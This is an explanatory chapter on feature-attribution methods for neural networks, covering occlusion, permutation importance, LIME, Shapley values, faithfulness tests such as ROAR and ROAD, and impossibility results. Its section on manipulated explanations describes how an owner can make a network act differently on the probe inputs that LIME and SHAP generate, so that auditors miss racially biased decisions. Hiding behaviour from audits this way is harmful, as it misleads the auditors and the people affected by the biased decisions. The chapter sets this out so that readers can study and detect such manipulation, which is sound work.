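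Covering part of an image to measure its effect on a network's output is called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position to test whether the classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network classified the image as "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the most active filter in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The output therefore does not necessarily depend on a strongly active unit.

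The result depends on the size of the masked region. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) reports that removing a single pixel has a negligible effect on networks used to find galaxies that bend the light of more distant ones. It masked rings five pixels wide instead, because the bent light appears at a typical distance from the centre. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving a 35-pixel square one pixel at a time takes 36,100 runs, while covering the image once takes only 49.

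### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset, gives a global score:

importance of xj = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss on the original data

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) traces the method to Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. It divides the loss after shuffling an input by the original loss, instead of subtracting one from the other, so a score of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the input and 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. The *Model Interpretation* chapter of the textbook mlr3book recommends using test data that the model hasn't trained on, since the score is meant to reflect how well the model generalises.

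An input's permutation importance depends on how much the input varies. Take the earlier dataset with one example at (1, 1, 1) and nine at (0.4, 1, 1), and suppose the network's outputs of 2.6 and 0.6 are the correct answers. The x2 and x3 columns hold only ones, so shuffling either changes nothing and both inputs score 0. Shuffling x1 moves the single 1 to another example nine times in ten, which makes two of the ten outputs wrong by 2.0 and the average squared error 0.8. Otherwise the 1 stays in place and the error is 0, so the expected score is 0.72. Permutation importance therefore ranks x1 first and scores x2 at 0, even though zeroing x2 at (1, 1, 1) lowers the output most. For a linear model fitted by least squares, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that the expected score is proportional to the squared coefficient times the input's squared spread around its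 average.

An input's measured importance also depends on the model, since two models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest and highest importance an input has among all models with nearly the best accuracy. They can compute this range for some simple classes of model, but computing it for neural networks remains an open problem.

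### Fitting a simple model to many removals

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several inputs at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words from a text, or grey out random sets of "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They run the model on each altered copy and fit a linear model g to the outputs f by minimising

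Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z lists which parts are present. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the scores, and LIME keeps only a small number of them so that people can read the result.

On the small network, fitting all eight subsets with equal weight gives −0.5 + 1.0·z1 + 1.5·z2 + 0.1·z3. The fit predicts 2.1 for the full input instead of 2.6, because a linear model can't represent the interaction. If each removed input divides a copy's weight by three, the scores become 1.5, 2.0 and 0.1. As the weighting gets steeper, they approach 2.0, 2.5 and 0.1, the drops in output from removing each input alone. So the analyst's choice of how strongly to favor copies close to the original can double the score of x1.

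Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a deep image network, took about ten minutes. The method helped find models that predicted well for bad reasons. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

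LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it divides the input into. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photos "retro", which no set of present and absent patches can explain. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the scores also have some uncertainty. Random sampling alone can make two explanations of the same prediction differ.

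### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the players are inputs, and v(S) is the network's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With N for the set of all n inputs, the score of input i is:

φi = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

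The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs it is 1/3 when S has no members or two, and 1/6 when S has one. Using the table of eight outputs:

x1: 1/3·0 + 1/6·2.0 + 1/6·0 + 1/3·2.0 = 1.0  
x2: 1/3·0.5 + 1/6·2.5 + 1/6·0.5 + 1/3·2.5 = 1.5  
x3: 1/3·0.1 + 1/6·0.1 + 1/6·0.1 + 1/3·0.1 = 0.1

The scores add up to 2.6. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, list the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

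- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is completeness under another name.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

For the small network, we can calculate the scores from the axioms without using the formula. Linearity lets us score the terms 2·z1·z2, 0.5·z2 and 0.1·z3 separately. The efficiency and dummy axioms assign all of the second term to x2 and all of the third to x3. In the first term, x1 and x2 are interchangeable, so by symmetry each gets 1.0.

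Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per input, including LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy completeness, give absent inputs no credit, and are consistent, which means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every set as before, its score doesn't fall. They also asked people to divide the credit in two simple stories, and the answers agreed more with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports Shapley values as a fair way to share credit, but has little bearing on whether they describe a large network well. The proof also applies only once v is fixed, which requires deciding what "absent" means.

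### Why the rankings disagree

Every method here gives x3 a score of 0.1 and gives x2 a clear 0.5 through h2. They differ only in how they divide the contribution of h1:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Credit for h1 (x1 and x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 4 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.1 | 1.33 and 0.67 |
| Zeroing one input | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2 and 2 |
| LIME with equal weights | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
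| Shapley values | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 and 1 |

The gradient-based methods rank x1 first, and the methods that set inputs to zero rank x2 first. In h1, x1 has a weight of 2 and x2 has a weight of 1, so gradients give x1 twice as much credit there, and its lead is larger than the 0.5 that x2 gets elsewhere. Removal only compares fully present inputs with fully absent ones. Removing either input turns h1 off, so both get equal credit for h1 despite their different weights, and the extra 0.5 puts x2 ahead.

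Both rankings are valid. The gradient is more useful to someone who can adjust the inputs slightly, and removal is more useful to someone deciding whether to collect an input at all. If the network had no interactions and no thresholds, all five methods would agree at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, so disagreement between them is a sign that inputs act together.

### Getting Shapley values from fewer runs

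An exact calculation runs the network on all 2ⁿ subsets of its n inputs, about a million runs for 20 inputs and a billion for 30. The oldest shortcut is to add the inputs one at a time in random orders and average how much each one changes the output. In the order x1, x2, x3, the three inputs of the small network add 0, 2.5 and 0.1. Each run helps score at most two inputs, the one just added and the one about to be added. Some methods use every run to score every input, but *PolySHAP* (2026) notes that simple versions of them have a higher variance.

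Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a linear fit like LIME's. They proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if a subset with s of the n inputs has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size, and the fit must match the outputs for the empty and full sets. With ten inputs, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. In practice the analyst fits only a sample of subsets, and the estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows, as *Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates on a case small enough to compute in full. The sample can still be large: Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 for handwritten digits.

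Pairing each subset with its complement makes the estimates much more accurate. In the small network, the reverse order x3, x2, x1 adds 2.0 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 0.1 for x3. Averaging this with the first order gives 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1, which are the exact Shapley values after six distinct runs instead of eight. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why this works. Any v splits into an even part, which is the same for a set and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them:

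v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing cancels the even part. Earlier work had proved that paired Kernel SHAP is exact for functions whose interactions involve at most two inputs, as in the small network.

OddSHAP fits only the odd part and uses decision trees to estimate which larger interactions matter. On a crime dataset with 101 inputs and about 11,000 runs, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP, a refinement of Kernel SHAP, and 2.7 for random orders. It had the best average rank over eight test cases, but another recent method, RegressionMSR, was more accurate on a text classifier with 14 inputs.

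Those methods choose their subsets by a rule fixed in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of subsets using the results so far. It uses a statistical model of v to estimate how uncertain the Shapley values still are, then runs the network on the pair predicted to reduce this uncertainty most. Across 14 test cases, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half the runs. An earlier adaptive method needed up to 23 hours for 2,048 runs. ShapleyOG chooses subsets 233 to 1,634 times faster than that method, but this step is still slow enough that OddSHAP is faster overall when one run of the network takes a hundredth of a second. When a run takes a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time.

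Another way to reduce the number of runs is to train a second network to output the scores. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes how FastSHAP trains this network once and then produces Shapley values in real time. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP instead passes Shapley values for small components of the original network backwards, much as DeepLIFT does. This is fast, but it treats the inputs as independent and the original network as roughly linear.

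### What stands in for a missing input

Most networks can't accept a missing input, so a removed input has to be replaced with something. Zero or grey is simple, but a black patch in an image can look like an object, and it adds edges that weren't there before. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes patches of random pixels as an alternative. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves colours and rough shapes, so the network may still recognise a blurred sky. In a table, the column's average works well for a temperature but badly for a yes-or-no column, where it may be 0.5, which is neither yes nor no.

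Drawing replacement values from the data avoids the need to choose a single baseline. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output over all examples that share the known values in S. This average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee first assume that the inputs are independent, which lets them replace missing inputs with values from random examples. If the model is also linear, they can use the missing inputs' averages instead. Replacing inputs with values from random examples gives interventional Shapley values, while SHAP's original definition gives observational ones. The causal meaning of either kind is a separate question.

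The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the reference data is at (0, 0, 0) and half is at the earlier baseline of (0.5, 1, 1), which gives x1 all the credit. Averaging the Shapley values for the two baselines gives 1.5, 0.75 and 0.05, so x1 now comes first.

Real values can still form impossible combinations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats examples from earlier work in which shuffling produced retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The network has to extrapolate to such cases, and its training did not determine how it would do so.

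If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, training could produce either h1 or the earlier alternative, ReLU(3·x2 − 2). But zeroing x1 alone at (1, 1, 1) lowers the output by 2.0 with h1 and by 0 with the alternative. The scores differ only because zeroing x1 creates (0, 1, 1), an input that can't occur. The score may be acceptable for a question about this particular network, but it is a poor guide to what is needed to fit the data.

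Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the replacements by predicting each input from the others, shuffling only the part that the prediction misses, and adding it back. They first transform the values to follow a normal distribution, which keeps the results within the range of the data. The restricted score is more reliable, but it measures only what an input adds beyond the others. If x1 and x2 are always equal, there is nothing left to shuffle and both score zero, although the network needs at least one of them.

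*TRIP* (2025) checks whether shuffling a column creates unfamiliar examples, but doesn't repair them. It adds a column of random numbers before training and tests whether shuffling a real column moves examples further from familiar data than shuffling the random one does. For images, Sarpong and Commey describe methods that fill gaps with a generative model, but point out that someone then has to verify that model too.

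### Removing parts of a prompt

An analyst can delete a sentence from a language model's prompt without putting anything in its place. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines the effect of a deletion as the difference between the model's outputs with and without the deleted tokens, and trains models to predict that effect without carrying out the deletion.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which deleting an input understates its contribution. The prompt contained a puzzle about workers' output, a requirement to convert the units, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. The model answered 1 in all five attempts. Removing the unit requirement changed all five answers. Removing the puzzle's size and the workers' rates changed only one, because the model had nothing to calculate and gave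 small numbers that usually happened to be 1. These essential facts therefore scored only 0.2.

Long prompts make the number of runs a problem again. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for documents that a search system adds to a prompt, but describes this as feasible only for small numbers of documents, such as six, which take 64 subsets. The method in *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), can handle many more parts. It deletes random sets of sentences and records p, the probability that the model would still give its original response. It then fits a linear model to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike p, has no upper or lower limit.

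In one case, 32 deletions were enough to score the sentences in a 98-sentence prompt. With more unknown scores than measurements, an ordinary fit would have no unique solution, so ContextCite uses the lasso, a method that sets most coefficients to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter for a given statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true. When they planted malicious instructions in the prompt, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time. The method would work less well for an answer that draws on dozens of sentences.

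An input's contribution can also be removed without deleting its text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a token's place in the prompt but drops the information it contributes to the probability of the response.

Researchers disagree about what a score should be when the model already knows the content of the prompt. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on some of the passages that later appeared in their prompts, and compared the scores before and after training. Across four methods and three models, the agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Three of the methods, including ContextCite, gave lower scores after training. They also adapted the methods to distinguish passages the model had learned from passages that were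 new to it, but the best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

They regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer can look irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intended the low scores, because no part of the prompt should get credit if the model answers from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues have the better case if removal is meant to measure what the output depends on, since the answer would be the same without the passage. But a reader who uses the scores to find evidence for the answer could discard the passage that confirms it.

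## Do the scores reflect what the network uses?

For the small network at (1, 1, 1), integrated gradients ranks x1 first and Shapley values rank x2 first. Both sets of scores add up to 2.6, so we can't use the total to decide which ranking describes the network better. Sarpong and Commey point out that a complete method trivially passes any test of whether its scores add up. Tests of faithfulness therefore compare the scores with something else, usually the measured effect of changing or removing the inputs.

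### Deleting inputs in order of their scores

A deletion curve starts from the full input, removes the inputs from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the curve falls quickly. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and adds the inputs in the same order, so it should rise quickly. With zero as the replacement, the small network gives:

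| Order of the inputs | Deletion curve | Insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 (integrated gradients) | 2.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0, 2.5, 2.6 |
| x2, x1, x3 (Shapley values) | 2.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 2.5, 2.6 |

The Shapley order does better on both curves, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the Shapley calculation and the test both set inputs to zero.

Researchers who work with text often use two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when we delete the top-ranked inputs, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those inputs, and should be small. Suppose one explanation of the small network includes only x1 and another includes only x3. Deleting x1 lowers the output by 2.0 and deleting x3 lowers it by 0.1, so x1 scores better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only x1 lowers the output by 2.6, because x1 alone can't switch on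 h1, while keeping only x3 lowers it by 2.5, so x3 scores better on sufficiency.

A third measure, infidelity, uses the scores to predict how much the output will change. For scores φ and a random change I to the input, it is the average of

(Σi φi·Ii − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

and lower is better. The result depends on which changes the analyst chooses. For very small changes, the gradient predicts the small network perfectly and the Shapley values don't. If each change sets one input to zero, the gradient's infidelity is 1.33 and that of the Shapley values is 0.67.

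In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the disagreement isn't just measurement error, because "accurately represents the model" doesn't specify which changes to compare or how to combine the results, so those choices have to be justified for a particular use. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, listing the principal reasons for the rejection. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons and found that the purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but didn't settle others.

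### Retraining after the deletion

Deletion tests also have the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured its effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, so most of the original fall came from showing the network pictures unlike any in its training.

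Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds the retraining in. It works as follows:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test picture with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from a random start on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

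Removing the inputs that a good method ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone.

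They then compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU) all did worse than the random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from noisy copies of the image, did no better. But squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than the random ranking.

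These results don't show that integrated gradients describes a trained network worse than guessing would. ROAR tests a new network, which can learn to use whatever information the deletion left. In the earlier example where x1 and x2 are always equal, retraining without x1 doesn't lower accuracy, even though the original network uses x1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone.

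Pictures are full of such copies, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If a method marks scattered pixels for deletion, a new network can work out what was there from the neighbours that remain, which it cannot do when the method marks a solid patch. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a ROAR test on small photographs found that deleting the pixels marked by integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, did much better. The researchers suspected that smoothness was helping, so they blurred their own method's maps, and its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps. A method can therefore score well on ROAR partly because it marks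 pixels in clumps.

### What the shape of the deleted area gives away

Another objection to ROAR is that the position of the deleted area can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The new network can then use the position of the blank area to answer correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good method gets a bad score.

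Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the correct class, M the mask of deleted pixels and x′ the altered picture. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. We want to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term would cancel the second, but it becomes zero if the mask is visible in the altered picture, for example when all deleted pixels have a colour reserved for them.

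Rong and colleagues make the mask hard to see. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each deleted pixel with a noisy linear combination of its neighbours. Previously, a method could do well when the test deleted the most relevant pixels first and badly when it deleted the least relevant first. ROAD made the rankings of methods much more consistent between the two orders. Rong and colleagues also found that they could then skip the retraining without changing the results significantly, which cut the computation by up to 99%.

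Another advantage of skipping the retraining is that the test examines the original network. ROAD has become a common check, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on three ImageNet classifiers. The paper's method had the best overall score on all three, but on two of them a rival was ahead by 0.001 to 0.003 when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Differences that small don't mean much, especially since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well.

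Another way to keep altered inputs from being unfamiliar is to train the network on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a given family of changes to within a set tolerance, and the network must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Most published deletion tests fail the second condition because few networks were trained on partly deleted inputs. The condition is easy to meet when building a new model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

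### Randomising the network

If a method explains what a network has learned, its scores should change when we destroy that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output down, and compared the new score maps with the original.

Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In a picture of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after many layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated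 to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background appears in the map even if the network is random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same effect with LRP, whose maps kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized.

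In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, so it had learned nothing general about digits. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the integrated gradients maps still showed its shape. An analyst judging the maps by eye could have accepted them as explanations of a working classifier.

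*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the pictures in these tests confounded the result. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, maps of a trained network and a random one can both show that object, since there is little else to show. The researchers instead made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed, as the plain gradient did. It highlighted the object that mattered to each trained network, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

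The critics agree that a method is useless for debugging if it ignores the model, but they object to using the original test to choose between methods. In any case, passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, and such scores can still be wrong.

### A cancer classifier with 60,660 inputs

*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, December 2026) combines several of these tests and shows that an explanation can look convincing even when it has little to do with the trained network. Grundy trained a network to identify 33 types of tumour from the activity, or expression, of 60,660 genes. The network classified 93.1% of the test samples correctly. Grundy then used several attribution methods to rank the genes for each tumour type.

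Biologists usually judge such a ranking by whether the top genes make sense. Gradient times input did well by that standard, picking out KLK3, ALB, TG and SFTPB, well-known markers of the prostate, liver, thyroid and lung. Grundy also compared its top genes with a database of gene sets that respond together in experiments, and found 54 statistically significant matches. Random genes with similar expression levels gave 14.9 matches on average, and the plain gradient gave none.

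But two controls that didn't use the trained classifier also passed. One ranked genes by their average expression, and the other ran the attribution methods on untrained networks. Both gave a larger number of significant matches than the random genes did, and the matches fitted the right tissues. Multiplying by the input is again a likely reason. Liver cells make a lot of albumin, so the albumin gene, ALB, has a large input value in a liver tumour and can rank high even if the weights are random.

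Changing the inputs showed clearer differences between the methods. Grundy replaced the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured the fall in the classification margin, which is how far the tumour type's score exceeds the others. These scores are logits, the raw outputs before the network turns them into probabilities.

| Ranking used to choose the ten genes | Fall in the margin (logits) |
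|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attribution from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average expression | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar expression | less than 1 |

The trained network's rankings beat every control, so they contained some information about that network. But the untrained network's ranking produced about 70% of the effect. Reporting only the fall of 28.6 logits, with random genes as the comparison, would have greatly overstated how much the attribution revealed about the trained network. Replacing genes can also create expression profiles unlike any in the training data, so these unfamiliar inputs may cause part of every fall in the table.

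The plain gradient probably did badly because it leaves out expression, so it can rank a gene highly even when its expression is too low for replacing it to matter.

The lists of marker genes were also unstable. Grundy compared them using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on either. It averaged 0.20 across different configurations of the model and 0.23 across different random starts. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.20 share a third of their genes. This is far more than chance would give with 60,660 genes, but retraining the model would still change most of the markers. Each list may still accurately reflect what its own network uses, since many genes carry the same information about tissue and networks can rely on different ones. But no single list can be read as the genes that define a cancer. Grundy concludes that the gene sets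 mainly reflect the tissue a tumour came from, not what makes it malignant.

Relevance scores don't always just follow expression levels. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) scored genes in models trained on individual cells, and found that the scores picked out known marker genes better than expression values did. For blood cell subtypes, the scores matched known markers better when the model's prediction was correct, which is some evidence that they track what the model is doing. Still, Grundy's results with untrained networks show why the recovery of known markers needs to be checked against an untrained network.

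### How much do the methods disagree?

Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that attribution methods still often disagree. *Position*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tested attribution on networks that predict where transcription factors, proteins that control genes, attach to DNA. Different methods often gave conflicting results for the same prediction. They could also miss the short DNA patterns these proteins are known to recognise, and fail to reflect how the network reached its decision. The paper calls for rules like those for clinical trials, including reports of when a method fails.

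If a known pattern covers 20 of 200 positions in a stretch of DNA, a random ranking will place about 10% of its top positions inside the pattern, or about 5% if the pattern covers only 10. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the chance level with every overlap score. It re-analyses a genomics audit and finds that the overlap scores lacked a random baseline, although the audit's own guidelines required one. It also recommends reporting the network's prediction on a fully masked input. Readers need this number, which takes one extra run, to tell how far a deletion curve could have fallen.

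Scores for the internal parts of language models aren't much more reliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features, which are patterns of activity inside a model, then changed each feature directly and measured the effect on the output. The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and gave practically no information about its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier on top of the features predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Pruning internal parts is itself a deletion test, although it mostly tests the parts ranked lowest.

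### Explanations that someone has manipulated

Someone who wants to hide what a network does can also cause errors in the scores deliberately, by changing how the network behaves on the unrealistic inputs that removal methods create.

Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in all real examples, and the owner of the small network wants x1 to look irrelevant. Adding a third hidden unit is enough:

y = 2·h1 + h2 + 2·ReLU(x2 − x1)

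On every real example x2 − x1 is 0, so no prediction changes. But if an auditor sets x1 to zero at (1, 1, 1), the new unit adds 2.0, which cancels the 2.0 that h1 loses. The output stays at 2.6, so x1 scores zero instead of 2.0.

Dylan Slack and colleagues did this on a realistic scale in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built classifiers that made racially biased decisions about real records, but detected the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate and judged those on harmless inputs. The explanations could then largely hide the bias. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier work showing that gradient-based maps can be manipulated too. An auditor who can only query the network should therefore be cautious about a reassuring explanation from an owner with something to hide. Replacing inputs with values that occur together in real data makes the trick harder, because the test records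 then look more like real ones.

### A limit on complete and linear scores

Better tests can't fix every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods can't, in general, tell us how the output will respond if an input changes somewhat. People often use the methods for this purpose. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

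The theorem covers methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the change from the baseline output) and linear. Linear here means that the method treats separate inputs separately. That is, when the network computes a sum of functions of one input each,

f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

the score of each input must be the same as if its own function were the whole network. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

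To see the problem, take three functions of a single input, with a baseline of 0:

u(x) = x  
v(x) = 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)  
w(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions u, v and w are all 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 at x = 1. But near that point u is rising, v is flat and w is falling, so we can't tell from the score whether to raise x, lower it or leave it alone. A score of 0 doesn't show that the function is flat either. The function −x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 at both 0 and 1, so x scores 0 at x = 1, even though the function is rising there.

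The proof generalises this trick to any behaviour near the example and any score. Because the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood, we can bend the function in between until the difference from the baseline produces the chosen score. With several inputs, linearity lets us do this for one input without affecting the others. The network only needs to be able to represent such bent functions, and ReLU networks of moderate size can.

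Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on tests. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides between two behaviours, A and B, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing A when A is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing B when B is true, each for the least favourable network. The theorem is:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

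A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always choosing B gives 0 + 1 = 1. So no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that these failures are not limited to worst-case functions that training rarely produces. First, they prove that for a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time, given a suitable baseline. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to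 guessing on images. The image test was harsh, however, because it considered single pixels, and few people care about the effect of one pixel.

The theorem is less damaging when we use complete methods as intended, to estimate how the output changes when an input is set to 0. For u, v and w, setting x to 0 lowers the output by exactly 1, which is the score. Pruning an input requires this kind of estimate, and the theorem doesn't rule out a good one. Interactions can still make the estimate wrong. In the small network, x1 has a Shapley value of 1.0, but setting it to 0 lowers the output by 2.0. The serious mistake is to read a score as a prediction about nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

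Several ways of answering the question about nearby inputs remain. If the model is linear, the usual methods all get it right. If the change is small enough, the gradient is reliable, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, one can simply run the network on nearby inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input, and we want to know whether moving one input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

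1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

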